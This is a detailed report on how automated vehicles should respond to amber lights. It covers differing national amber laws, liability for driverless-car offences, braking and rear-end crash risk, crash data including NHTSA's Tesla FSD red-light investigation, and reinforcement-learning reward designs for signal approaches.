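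New South Wales sometimes requires drivers to stop even if they will cross the stop line. Rule 57 of its road rules, published on AustLII, requires a stop if "the driver can stop safely before reaching the stop line". A driver who can't, but can still stop safely before the junction, must stop before the junction. Suppose the junction begins 5 metres beyond the line, and an automated car that needs 42 metres to stop is 40 metres from the line at amber onset. The car must stop, even though it will end up 2 metres past the line. If its software checked only whether it could stop before the line, the car would drive on illegally.

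Many Australian drivers seem to believe that their amber rule is permissive. The Queensland Government's *Traffic lights, U-turns and overhead lane controls* corrects people who think it is enough to get the front tyres over the line before red. In New South Wales, failing to stop at amber when it was safe to do so carries a fine of A$562 and three demerit points, the same as running a red light, according to the motoring organisation NRMA's *Will I get fined for driving through an amber traffic light?* (2025).

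German law is stricter as written. Section 37 of the road traffic regulations orders drivers at amber to wait before the junction for the next signal and contains no exception, but the courts have added one. *Strafbare Verkehrsunfallprovokation durch rechtmäßiges Verhalten?* (Scheffler, 1993), a law journal article on drivers who provoke crashes by braking lawfully, sets out the case law. A driver must stop if medium braking with the ordinary foot brake is enough, and must drive on if only sharp braking would do. Some courts also recognise a stretch of road on which the driver may decide either way.

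Section 38(2) of Austria's road traffic act, as quoted in a decision on the legal site JUSLINE, requires drivers at amber who can no longer stop safely to drive on. A controller that always makes an emergency stop when it can't get through before red could therefore break Austrian law.

China's rule is the hardest to classify. Article 38 of *中华人民共和国道路交通安全法实施条例* (2017), the regulations implementing its Road Traffic Safety Law, permits vehicles that have already crossed the stop line to continue at amber, but has no provision for those that haven't. If this permission implies that no other vehicle may continue, the rule is harsher than Britain's, because even a car one metre from the line at 50 km/h would have to stop. The Shanghai researchers 沈, 沈 and 张 (2014) complained in *黄灯信号与交通安全*, a paper on amber lights and road safety, that the law left the question unsettled and that drivers therefore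 reacted inconsistently. They concluded that a moving vehicle may pass.

### The same car under both rules

The automated car in the earlier example is travelling at 15 m/s on a dry road towards a light with a 3-second amber. It can stop if it is at least 42 metres from the line when the light changes, and it can cross before red if it is no more than 45 metres away. If the light changes when the car is 44 metres away, it is in the option zone. By holding its speed, it would cross the line after 2.9 seconds, just before red.

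Driving on is lawful under a permissive rule but an offence under a restrictive one, because the car could have stopped by braking at less than 3 m/s². This holds however long before red the car crosses. With a 5-second amber, the restrictive rule forbids the car to drive on if it is between 42 and 75 metres from the stop line, while the permissive rule allows it. This range is the option zone, and the two rules disagree throughout it and nowhere else. The longer the amber, the wider the range of distances over which they disagree.

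Autoware stops at amber whenever it can. A restrictive rule requires this, even at a long amber where stopping may look overcautious. A developer who uses the same controller in California and Queensland needs a setting for the option zone, or has to accept unnecessary stops in California.

A car that drives on may also have less than 3 seconds before the light turns red. British regulations require amber to last 3 seconds but accept any duration within a quarter of a second of that. If amber lasts 2.75 seconds, a car at 15 m/s covers only 41 metres, so the car that started 44 metres away enters on red.

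The two rules usually agree in the dilemma zone. On a wet road, where its developers have lowered the braking limit to 2 m/s², the car needs nearly 61 metres to stop. If the light turns amber when the car is 50 metres from the line and it keeps a steady speed, it will cross a third of a second after red, which is an offence under either rule. To stop at the line, it would have to brake at about 2.5 m/s². That exceeds the developers' limit, but wet tarmac usually allows much harder braking, so a court is unlikely to accept that the car couldn't stop safely. The dilemma zone depends on the braking limit that engineers choose, and the law doesn't excuse a driver for preferring a gentler stop.

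Ice can leave a car with no lawful option. If the tyres can provide only 1 m/s² of deceleration, the car can't stop within 50 metres. The restrictive rule would excuse it for crossing on amber, but the light is red by the time it arrives. The British regulations make exceptions to the red signal for emergency vehicles and a few similar uses, but not for a car that couldn't stop.

The remaining way to obey the law is to approach more slowly. China's implementing regulations limit vehicles to 30 km/h on icy roads. Even at that speed, a car that can brake at only 1 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay needs 37 metres to stop, but covers only 25 metres during a 3-second amber. It would have to slow to 19 km/h to avoid the dilemma. German courts cited by Scheffler have held that drivers don't have to slow down merely because a green phase may be ending, though they still have a general duty to drive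 at a speed that suits the road.

### When a machine can stop "safely"

Restrictive rules depend on the word "safely", and legislators wrote them for human drivers. Applied to an automated car, they lead to an argument with an awkward conclusion:

1. A vehicle must stop at amber if it can stop safely.
2. Whether it can do so depends on its speed, its brakes, the road surface, the time before braking starts and the traffic behind.
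3. An automated car can start braking sooner than a person, and may be able to brake harder without losing control.
4. It can therefore stop safely from positions where a human driver could not.
5. Its duty to stop therefore begins closer to the line, and it must stop in places where the human driver behind would expect it to go.

*BGE 90 IV 98* (1964), a decision of Switzerland's highest court, the Bundesgericht, supports the second premise. A driver named Bracher was travelling through Zurich at 50 km/h when the light turned amber 25 metres ahead of him. He drove on and passed the signal before it turned red. The police judge fined him 10 francs, and he appealed.

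Bracher argued that he needed 27 metres to stop, with 14 for a one-second reaction and 13 for braking. The court accepted the 13 metres because his Alfa Romeo had very good brakes, the road was flat and dry, and the judges considered a deceleration of nearly 7.6 m/s² quite possible for a modern car. But they allowed him only 0.6 to 0.7 seconds to react, because he could see the signal from a long way off and should have been ready for it to change. That reduced his stopping distance to 23 metres at most, and the court upheld the fine.

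The court used that car's braking ability and adjusted the reaction time to what it could expect of the driver. The driver would have had to brake at about 6 m/s², twice the rate that traffic engineers assume, to stop in the 25 metres available. An automated car with a 0.3-second delay would have needed to brake at 4.6 m/s².

An Austrian administrative tribunal also adjusted the reaction time. Green lights in Austria flash before changing to amber, which gives drivers notice. UVS Kärnten (1995) therefore held that a driver can no longer stop safely when the distance left is shorter than the braking distance plus about half the usual reaction distance. If judges will halve a human's reaction distance because of a flashing light, there seems to be little reason for them to allow a computer the full second.

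The table applies these approaches to a car travelling at 15 m/s. The last column gives the distance beyond which the car would have to stop.

| Reading of "safely" | Delay before braking | Deceleration | Must stop if farther than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary braking, human driver | 1 s | 3 m/s² | 52.5 m |
| Ordinary braking, automated car | 0.3 s | 3 m/s² | 42 m |
| Hard braking, alert human driver (Bundesgericht) | 0.65 s | 7.6 m/s² | 24.6 m |
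| Hard braking, automated car | 0.3 s | 7.6 m/s² | 19.3 m |

The choice between ordinary and hard braking moves the boundary by more than twice the roughly 10 metres that come from the computer's faster reaction. Most of the dispute over a machine's duty is therefore about how hard the law requires any vehicle to brake, and legal systems differed on this long before automated cars existed.

Jurisdictions differ largely in how they treat the risk to the car behind. Scheffler reports that in Germany, a driver who can stop with medium braking must do so even if it endangers the driver behind, who is responsible for keeping a safe distance. The Swiss court had earlier held that drivers need not make an emergency stop at a signal, but it abandoned that view in the 1964 judgment, at least for cases where no other vehicle follows immediately behind. In Britain, *Light signals controlling traffic*,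 an extract from the Highway Code, allows a driver to go on when so close to the line "that to pull up might cause an accident", which is not limited to rear-end crashes. The South Australian government's advice, quoted in WYZA's *Are you doing the right thing when the traffic light turns*, also takes the risk of a rear-end crash into account.

Suppose the driver behind takes one second to react and can then brake at 6 m/s². If the automated car brakes at 3 m/s² from 15 m/s, a gap of 3 metres is just enough to avoid a collision. If it brakes at 7.6 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of 19 metres, and many drivers in town follow more closely than that.

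### A machine's threshold or a human one

The wording of several rules favours a threshold specific to the automated vehicle. The British and Hong Kong exceptions depend on whether the vehicle can be stopped safely, not on whether an average driver could stop it. A vehicle with faster controls and better brakes can stop safely in a shorter distance, so on a literal reading the exception applies only when it is closer to the stop line.

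The purpose of the rule supports the same conclusion. Scheffler argues that red, and therefore amber, exists mainly to protect cross traffic. If a car can stop without endangering anyone, the only reason to let it drive on and put cross traffic at risk is that a driver with slower reactions could not have stopped safely.

One argument for a human threshold is predictability, since the driver behind may expect the car to keep going where most human drivers would.

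This kind of expectation mattered in a German fraud case. A driver who had gone through several amber lights noticed that the car behind was doing the same. At the next amber he braked normally so that the other car would hit him and he could claim on the insurance. The Federal Court of Justice treated this as a criminal interference with traffic, partly because he had exploited the other driver's trust that he would keep driving as before. Scheffler disagreed, arguing that the law doesn't protect an expectation that someone will go on breaking it. When an automated car stops at amber, the stop is not part of a fraud, and on Scheffler's view the surprised driver behind has little ground for complaint, though the collision would still happen.

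A second objection is that if the duty to stop depends on an automated car's reaction delay and braking limit, a manufacturer can loosen its own legal duty by writing slower software or choosing a gentler braking limit. Unlike a human driver's reaction time, these settings are partly the manufacturer's decisions. Courts could avoid this by judging the car on what its hardware can do, but police officers at the roadside can't observe that, though they can compare the car's position with a standard distance for human drivers.

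These objections are stronger against harder braking than against faster reactions. An automated car that brakes at 3 m/s² from 45 metres is no harder to follow than a human who brakes at 3 m/s² from 55, although its stop may surprise the driver behind more. There is a good case for holding an automated car to its own reaction time, but making it brake at 6 or 7 m/s² is justified only when the road behind is clear, as the Swiss court recognised. An automated car with rear sensors can check that more reliably than a driver glancing in a mirror. Engineers who translate traffic rules into formal logic have to settle these questions in advance, because a computer can't evaluate "safely" without numbers.

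### Speeding up to beat the red

No rule quoted here suspends the speed limit at amber. In Britain, a car too close to stop may proceed as if the light were green, but it must keep to the speed limit and have due regard to the safety of other road users. NRMA warns that cameras at junctions in New South Wales can catch a speeding car whatever colour the light is. A car using the option in LunaticAI's simulator program that aims for 1.33 times the limit would therefore commit a definite speeding offence to avoid a possible signal offence.

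Under a permissive rule, a slow car can lawfully accelerate within the speed limit to cross before red. A restrictive rule lets a driver continue only if they already can't stop safely, and they can't justify crossing by accelerating until stopping becomes unsafe. Hong Kong's wording rules this out most clearly, because it applies the test at the moment the amber appears.

The NSW Government's web page *Traffic lights* advises drivers not to stop suddenly or speed up to get through. Under Rule 57, a driver who couldn't stop safely and has entered the junction must leave it as soon as it is safe. A car that enters at 5 m/s on a road with a 15 m/s limit can sensibly comply by accelerating gently. A controller that never accelerates at amber would follow the official advice but might leave the car in the junction when cross traffic starts.

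### Who answers for the offence

Rule 57 imposes its duty, and its penalty, on "a driver". When software is driving, legislators have to decide who takes the driver's place.

A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, *中华人民共和国道路交通安全法(修订草案)*, went to the national legislature in August 2026. Under Article 97, if an automated car broke a traffic law while its automated driving function was active, the authorities would deal with the manufacturer or importer. A company that believed the offence was unrelated to the function would have to prove it. The ordinary rules would still apply to cars that only assist a driver and to automated cars with the function switched off.

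The draft also requires automated vehicle models to pass a traffic-rule compliance test before manufacturers can produce or import them. The Ministry of Public Security and other departments would work out the details. They would need to clarify the rule for amber, because Article 34 of the draft defines the amber light only as a warning. Testers can't pass or fail a car in the option zone until someone decides whether Chinese law allows it to drive on.

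None of this was law when the legislature published the draft. The public had 30 days from 28 August to comment, the news outlet 紫牛新闻 reported in *道交法修订草案征求意见已公布，其中对自动驾驶汽车有多项规定* (2026). The draft then needs further readings and a majority vote of the legislature's standing committee, according to 财新网's *道交法修订草案新增专章规定 自动驾驶汽车正走进现实* (2026).

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control. If the vehicle does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the regulator can order changes or impose a financial penalty on the company.

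To be authorised under the Act, a vehicle must be able to travel with an acceptably low risk of committing traffic infractions. The government's safety principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. This is a minimum, so it leaves open whether an automated car must stop where a careful human could not. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

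Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since it amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The vehicle must be able to follow the traffic rules by itself. The law places separate duties on the manufacturer, the vehicle's keeper and a "technical supervisor", who can deactivate the vehicle remotely but doesn't have to watch it constantly. None of them is driving in the ordinary sense, so if the vehicle crosses at amber, it isn't obvious whom to fine unless one of them has neglected a duty.

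Since July 2026, a police officer in California who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice isn't a fine, but the department also controls the company's permit to operate. California's permissive amber rule allows a car to cross just before red, so an officer has no grounds to issue a notice for it. United Nations vehicle regulations cover the technical approval of automated systems and leave penalties for individual offences to national law.

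Under a restrictive rule, whoever is legally responsible for the car will need good records. A red-light camera photographs cars that enter after red, so it gives no evidence about a car that crossed on amber when it could have stopped. Proving or disproving that offence requires the car's speed and distance when the light turned amber, the available grip and the gap to the vehicle behind, all of which an automated car can record. China's draft would require manufacturers to give the police the data they need to deal with offences. A company that hadn't logged the gap behind would find it hard to argue that stopping was unsafe.

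## Braking hard or entering late: crashes and comfort

Whether a stop at amber is safe and comfortable depends largely on how hard the car brakes.

### Comfortable, firm and emergency braking

The earlier examples use 3 m/s², a common working limit for comfortable deceleration. Braking between 3 and 5 m/s² is firm, and braking between 5 m/s² and the tyres' limit of about 8 m/s² is emergency braking.

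When a vehicle brakes at 3 m/s², the seat belt and the passenger's muscles must resist a force of about 30% of the passenger's weight, rising to about 80% at 8 m/s². A shuttle that carries standing passengers needs a lower limit on braking than a car, because those passengers have only their feet and a handrail to steady them.

Some published figures for "comfortable" braking don't measure passenger comfort. Li, Li and colleagues, in *Behavioral Analysis and Impact Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026), fitted a traffic-simulation model to recordings of Waymo's vehicles. For stops at red and amber lights, the fitted model has a comfortable deceleration of 4 m/s² and a maximum of 7.5 m/s². But in this kind of model, researchers adjust the comfortable deceleration until the simulated cars move like the recorded ones. For left turns on a green arrow, the same method gave 8.5 m/s²,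 which is too hard to be comfortable for passengers.

Researchers can also ask people directly how braking feels. *Driver Behavior Estimation at Signalized Intersections...* (2026) reports an experiment in which drivers chose whether to stop or go at amber onset. After each stop, they rated the stress of the braking on a five-point scale. The researchers added runs with harder braking than drivers normally choose so that the ratings would also cover the uncomfortable range. But these drivers worked the brake pedal themselves, while a passenger in an automated car doesn't know when the braking will start and may tolerate less of it.

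Jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, needs its own limit. ISO 15622 is the international standard for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Above 20 m/s, it limits average braking to 3.5 m/s² and jerk to 2.5 m/s³. Below 5 m/s, the limits rise to 5 m/s² and 5 m/s³. Interpolating linearly between these speeds gives limits of about 4 m/s² and 3.3 m/s³ at 15 m/s. The standard covers routine driving, so it doesn't restrict what a car may do to avoid a crash.

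If an automated car starts braking gently, it has to brake harder later to stop in the same distance. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and is 45 metres from the line when the light turns amber, with a 0.3-second delay before it starts braking. If it could reach its full deceleration instantly, 2.8 m/s² would be enough to stop it at the line. If the deceleration builds up over one second, it has to reach 3.4 m/s².

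The smoother start helps the driver behind. The brake lights come on at the same moment in both cases, but a second later the car has slowed by 6 km/h instead of 10.

### The driver behind

Suppose a human driver is following the automated car at the same 15 m/s with a 1-second (15-metre) gap. The driver expects the car in front to go through the junction, as most drivers in its position would, and takes 1.5 seconds to start braking.

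The follower covers 22.5 metres in that time. If the automated car brakes at 3 m/s², it stops after 37.5 metres. Adding the original 15-metre gap gives the follower 52.5 metres in which to stop, of which 30 remain after the reaction time. Stopping from 15 m/s in 30 metres requires braking at 15²/(2 × 30) = 3.75 m/s². The follower has to brake harder than the automated car because the gap was half a second shorter than the reaction time.

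The same calculation gives much worse results when the automated car brakes harder:

| Automated car brakes at | Distance left once the follower reacts | Braking the follower needs | Outcome if the follower brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 30 m | 3.75 m/s² | Stops with 16 m to spare |
| 4.5 m/s² | 17.5 m | 6.4 m/s² | Stops with 3 m to spare |
| 6 m/s² | 11.25 m | 10 m/s² | Hits the car at 24 km/h |
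| 7.5 m/s² | 7.5 m | 15 m/s² | Hits the car at 37 km/h |

Much of the danger arises because the following driver doesn't expect the stop. A driver who was ready for it and reacted in 1 second would only have to brake as hard as the automated car. If the driver instead speeds up to follow the car through the junction, accelerating at 1 m/s² during the 1.5 seconds before braking, the braking needed in the first row rises from 3.75 to 4.7 m/s².

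An automated car with rear sensors can run this calculation. If it assumes the driver behind will take 1.5 seconds to react and can then brake at 6 m/s², it has to keep its own braking below about 4.3 m/s². The sensors measure the gap and the other car's speed, but the automated car has to assume a reaction time because it can't measure how closely the driver behind is paying attention.

### Fewer red-light entries, more rear-end crashes

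In *Should automated vehicles stop at yellow lights?*, Ruchiga, Sainct and colleagues simulated automated vehicles that respond to amber more strictly than human drivers do. They based the braking on deceleration rates observed in real automated vehicles at junctions. Abrupt braking cut red-light entries almost to zero but might increase rear-end collisions by up to 48% and make crashes more severe.

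The researchers also propose a different behaviour that they say can prevent 90% of accidents while still avoiding red-light entries. Their abstract doesn't describe this behaviour or specify which accidents the 90% refers to. Suppose abrupt braking by automated cars raised the number of rear-end collisions from 100 to 148. Preventing 90% of all 148 would leave about 15, but preventing 90% of the extra 48 would leave about 105, slightly more than the original 100. The 48% is an upper figure from a simulation, so it shows that abrupt braking could be a serious problem but not how large the problem is on real roads.

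A second simulation gives similar but less specific evidence. Li, Li and colleagues put their Waymo-based model into a simulated network around the University of Wisconsin–Madison. At high shares of automated vehicles, conflicts, or near-crashes, roughly tripled, and average speeds rose by around 80%. The model covers turns and green lights as well as stops, so it is unclear how many of the extra conflicts came from braking at amber.

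Red-light cameras offer evidence from real traffic, because they also make drivers stop more often. A driver who fears a fine may brake suddenly and surprise the driver behind. *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, presents the institute's research combining 35 earlier studies. If no cars had automatic emergency braking, cameras would increase rear-end crashes by 21% but reduce total crashes by 7% and injury crashes by about a fifth.

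The injury figure falls because cameras prevent worse crashes than they cause. In a side-on crash, only a door separates the occupants from a car that may be travelling at full speed. In a rear-end crash, the cars are moving in the same direction or one has stopped, and the boot of one and the bonnet of the other can crumple. Red-light running killed more than 1,000 people in the United States in 2023 and injured more than 135,000.

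*Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (2026) covers 2,273 two-vehicle rear-end crashes, in which the struck vehicles had a higher share of injured occupants than the striking vehicles. So when an automated car brakes too hard at amber, its own passengers bear much of the risk of injury.

Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision, helps the car behind stop in time. In the example above, the follower would have had to brake at 10 m/s², which is impossible, when the car in front braked at 6 m/s². If an automatic system had started braking after 0.8 seconds instead of 1.5, the follower would have needed only 5.2 m/s². Real systems may start later because their designers want to avoid false alarms.

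IIHS researchers compared rear-end crash rates at traffic lights in 19 US states, with and without the system on the striking vehicle. They estimate that if every vehicle had it, the increase in rear-end crashes at cameras would shrink by a third, from 21% to 14%. The institute expects nearly all US vehicles to have the system by 2045, so for many years some of the vehicles following automated cars will lack it.

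The camera results support stopping only when the car would otherwise enter on red, which seldom happens in the option zone. Where a restrictive law still requires a stop in that zone, an automated car can brake gently, while a driver who has just remembered the camera often has to brake hard.

Traffic engineers can also reduce red-light entries by lengthening the amber, which gives drivers no reason to brake suddenly. In an IIHS study in Philadelphia, a longer amber reduced violations by 36%, and cameras then cut the remaining violations by 96%.

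### How automated vehicles brake at signals

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated tests at the University of Michigan in which Autoware made 119 approaches to a light that turned amber. It stopped in 98 and drove on in 21. Every stop began with the car at least 1.93 seconds from the line at its current speed, and every pass began with the car no more than 1.64 seconds away.

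Autoware mostly braked gently. In 80 of the 98 stops, it started braking early enough that a deceleration of less than 1 m/s² would have stopped the car in time. When the light turned amber while the car was more than about 6 seconds from the line, the car did not brake until it was about 5 seconds away. When the car was closer, it started braking 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the light changed, a range that includes the delays assumed in the earlier examples.

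Every stop ended past the line, by a median of 0.97 metres and at most 1.61 metres. The researchers class overshoots of up to 1.2 metres as normal, although restrictive amber laws don't allow this margin.

Autoware passed the traffic-light test without a collision, although it failed eight of the 14 tests in the set. The traffic-light test involved no other vehicles, so nothing could have hit the car from behind. The car also approached slowly. The researchers treat 0.83 seconds from the line as the point where stopping requires a deceleration of 3 m/s², which implies a speed of about 5 m/s, or 18 km/h. At 15 m/s, stopping from the same number of seconds away requires three times that deceleration.

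In *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this driver-assistance feature by driving a Model Y through junctions in four Wisconsin cities. The feature avoided the amber decision by slowing and stopping for amber as it did for red. With no car ahead, it also slowed for green and would stop unless the driver pressed the accelerator to give it permission to continue.

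A car that slows for every green light needs less room to stop if amber appears, but drivers behind it have even less reason to expect braking at green than at amber. The experiments took place at night to limit disruption to other traffic, so they aren't a good guide to how following drivers would cope on a busy road.

It is also hard to observe enough amber lights in field studies. In a study of automated shuttles done for the US Federal Highway Administration, a shuttle cleared the junction after a change to amber in only one of 55 applicable approaches. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to examine properly how likely the shuttles were to stop.

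### Rear-end crashes on the road

Companies in the United States must report crashes involving automated driving systems to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, collected 2,450 of these crashes, from 2021 to August 2026. Jang compared only the 828 from 2021 to 2024 with crashes involving human drivers, because those were the years for which national data on human drivers were available.

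In rear-end crashes serious enough to cause a significant injury, set off an airbag or require a tow, driverless vehicles hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit. The uncertainty is wide, from about once for every four times to once for every twenty. For human drivers the ratio is one to one, since every such crash has a vehicle in front and a vehicle behind.

Automated vehicles may be good at not hitting the car ahead. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) attributes their lower rear-end risk to sensors that monitor the surroundings continuously and let the vehicles respond quickly. But the same ratio could arise if automated vehicles braked so abruptly that other drivers often hit them from behind.

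Jang looked for signs of this second effect. The automated vehicle was stationary at the moment of impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. Jang found no sign in these figures that abrupt braking had distorted the result. The figures are weak evidence, though, because a car that brakes hard may be stationary or still moving when the follower hits it. In the worked example, the car braking at 6 m/s² had only just stopped.

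The ratio also doesn't measure how often crashes happen. Jang cites Teoh and colleagues (2026), who found that Waymo's driverless vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. Other drivers can therefore be responsible for most of a fleet's rear-end crashes while the fleet has few crashes overall.

The written reports are also biased in favor of automated vehicles, because the companies that operate the vehicles write them. Jang used a language model to determine from the reports' descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded damage showed that the automated vehicle was the striking one in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only seven of them. Jang therefore based the main result on the recorded damage.

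*Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) classifies 105 of an earlier set of 322 automated-vehicle crashes as ones where the lead vehicle had stopped, and 35 as ones where it was slowing down. A car that brakes for amber could fall into either category, but so could one that had already been waiting at a red light or was slowing for a queue. Neither category specifies the colour of the signal, so these counts can't confirm or rule out the 48% increase from the simulation.

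### Vehicles that entered on red

In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, accelerates and brakes under a driver's supervision. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists six crashes, four of which caused injuries, in which a car using FSD approached a red light, continued into the junction and collided with other vehicles. Another 18 complaints and one media report alleged problems at red lights, such as failing to stop fully or displaying the wrong signal colour.

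At least some of the six crashes appear to have happened after the car had stopped completely. Several incidents took place at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested the fault might be repeatable. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action there.

The investigation has moved slowly. By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 company crash reports and four media reports, though these totals include other violations, such as driving on the wrong side of the road. In January, Tesla asked for more time because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to a memo from NHTSA (2026). NHTSA granted a further partial extension in March (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). In September, 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reported that the investigation was still at its preliminary stage and that NHTSA had not ordered a recall.

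NHTSA's opening document doesn't mention amber, and some of the incidents clearly don't involve deciding whether the car can cross before red. A car that stops at a red light and then sets off may have lost track of the signal, responded to one meant for another lane, or identified the red correctly and moved anyway. A better rule for amber wouldn't help a car that mistakes red for green, because the error is in how it perceives the signal.

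Timing can rule out some of the other cases. Suppose a car travelling at a steady 15 m/s enters 5 seconds after the light turned red. With a 3-second amber, it was 120 metres away at amber onset and could have stopped by braking at about 1 m/s², so the late entry can't have resulted from a close decision at amber. An entry half a second after red could equally have resulted from a close decision or from the software missing the change of colour.

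NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla for the data needed to separate these explanations. For each crash, Tesla must provide a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and shows how the software classified the signal, whether the classification was accurate and what the car planned to do. Investigators can attribute a late entry to the decision if the software correctly detected amber and planned to cross, or to perception if it detected green throughout.

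NHTSA is handling FSD's perception failures in poor visibility in a separate investigation, which has examined Tesla's switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone and the software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor.

The red-light investigation focuses on whether FSD acts so unexpectedly that the driver can't intervene in time. An amber light leaves a supervising driver very little time. If the light changes when the car is 45 metres from the line at 15 m/s, and the driver waits one second to see whether the car will brake and takes another second to react, only 15 metres remain. The driver would then have to brake at 7.5 m/s², close to the limit of the tyres, and the driver behind would still be unprepared for it.

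The public may not learn which explanation fits each case. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported in November that redactions in federal crash records make it unclear how much outsiders can find out. Nobody outside Tesla and the regulator can distinguish a misjudged amber from a missed red without knowing when the signal changed and what colour the software detected.

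## Ways of rewarding a learned controller at amber

A learned controller contains no amber rule that an investigator could read, so the place to look is its reward.

Most researchers who have trained controllers for cars approaching traffic lights were studying eco-driving, or choosing speeds that save energy, usually by timing the approach so that the car arrives on green. Amber was a side issue in this work. *Vehicle-Traffic Control with Limited-Capacity Connected/Automated Vehicles* (Ban, Angah and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 example in which Shi and colleagues trained a simulated car, alone on the road, with its total carbon dioxide emissions as the reward.

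In *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) reviewed the later work and found very few studies that dealt with amber. Some of the rewards they describe treat amber as green, some impose a single penalty for a violation, and one compares the car's speed with that of a car-following model. Their own reward uses the stopping distance. The review's descriptions of two of the earlier designs differ from the original publications.

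One example works for all of them. A car travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h) is 30 metres from the line when a 3-second amber begins. At a steady speed it crosses after 2.5 seconds, half a second before red. With a 0.3-second delay and braking at 3 m/s², it can stop in 27.6 metres, so it is in the option zone. The same car is in a dilemma zone if the road is wet, the braking limit drops to 2 m/s² and the amber begins when the car is 38 metres from the line. It then needs 39.6 metres to stop, and at a steady speed it crosses about 0.2 seconds after the light turns red.

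### Counting amber as green

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Eco-driving strategies using reinforcement learning for mixed traffic*, trained controllers on recorded city traffic, with a reward that balances safety, efficiency, energy and comfort. According to Kumar and colleagues, this reward treats green and amber alike. In its simplest form, such a reward is

r = (ordinary driving reward) − P if the car crosses on red

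where P is the penalty. In the option zone, driving on costs nothing and stopping costs time, so the policy earns more by driving on. That is lawful under a permissive amber rule and an offence under a restrictive one.

In the dilemma zone, the outcome depends on whether the policy can predict when the light will turn red. Yang and colleagues assume that the car receives the signal's phase and timing. The policy can then learn in training that holding its speed from 38 metres leads to the penalty P, and it will brake if P is larger than the reward lost by stopping.

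Without that timing, and with one code for both colours, the light would seem to change from green to red with no warning. A car 60 metres from the line when the light turns amber could stop by braking at 1.3 m/s². If it starts to respond only at red, it is 24 metres from the line and has to brake at 3.5 m/s². If it were 50 metres away when the light turned amber, the same delay would force it to brake at 6.9 m/s².

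Ren, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Eco-Driving With Deep Reinforcement Learning at Signalized Intersections*, trained their controller on signals with 60 seconds of green and 60 seconds of red. The published timings include no amber. Their reward penalises speeds outside a range calculated from the distance to the line, D, and the time left in the current phase, t:

on green: from D/t up to the speed limit

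on red: from D/(t + length of green) up to D/t

Using this controller at a real junction would require deciding which formula applies at amber, and the two give opposite results. If amber counts as green, the speed range for the car at 30 metres runs from 10 m/s to the simulated limit of 20 m/s. The car's speed is already within that range, and a further term that grows with the square of speed rewards going faster. At 38 metres the lower end of the range is 12.7 m/s, so the policy gets more reward for speeding up a little than for braking.

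If amber counts as red and 40 seconds of red follow it, the signal will turn green in 43 seconds, so the top of the range is 0.7 m/s. The car is suddenly 11 m/s too fast, and the reward favours braking as hard as the controller can.

### One penalty for a violation

A different design gives no signal reward at all until the car breaks the rule:

r = −P at the moment of red-light entry, and 0 otherwise

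Kumar and colleagues place *Automated eco-driving in urban scenarios using deep reinforcement learning* (Wegener, Koch and colleagues, 2021) in this group. The study reported energy savings of up to 11% over a system that advises drivers on the best speed for catching a green light.

In the option zone this reward again favours driving on, because crossing on amber is not a violation. In the dilemma zone the choice depends on whether the single penalty for a violation outweighs the reward lost by stopping. This penalty is harder to learn from because it arrives late. With steps of a tenth of a second, the car that starts 38 metres away crosses the line 32 steps after amber onset, and the training algorithm has to determine which of those 32 actions caused the penalty.

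A fixed penalty is also the same for crossing 0.2 seconds after red as for crossing 3 seconds after, although the first car probably enters during an all-red interval and the second may meet cross traffic. A designer could make P increase with each tenth of a second, but then a very late car could reduce its penalty by speeding up.

The review puts *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning-Based Eco-Driving Strategy for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, by Bai, Hao and colleagues, in the same group, but its published reward is more elaborate. The reward function multiplies the car's speed by the time left in the current phase, compares the result with the distance to the line, and then scores the car for accelerating, holding its speed or braking. It uses the same set of scores for amber and red.

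The paper prints the same condition twice, and one of the two should presumably be its opposite, so it isn't certain which scores apply when. Holding speed earns 0.5 in every case listed for amber and red, while braking earns 0.2 in one case and −0.5 in the other. Under either reading, then, braking never scores higher than holding speed in this part of the reward, whether the car is at 30 metres or at 38.

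Using the same scores for amber and red also causes a problem that correcting the misprint wouldn't solve. A car that would arrive before the phase ends should slow down if the light is red, because it will turn green next, but can drive on if the light is amber, because it will turn red next. One set of scores therefore can't be right for both colours.

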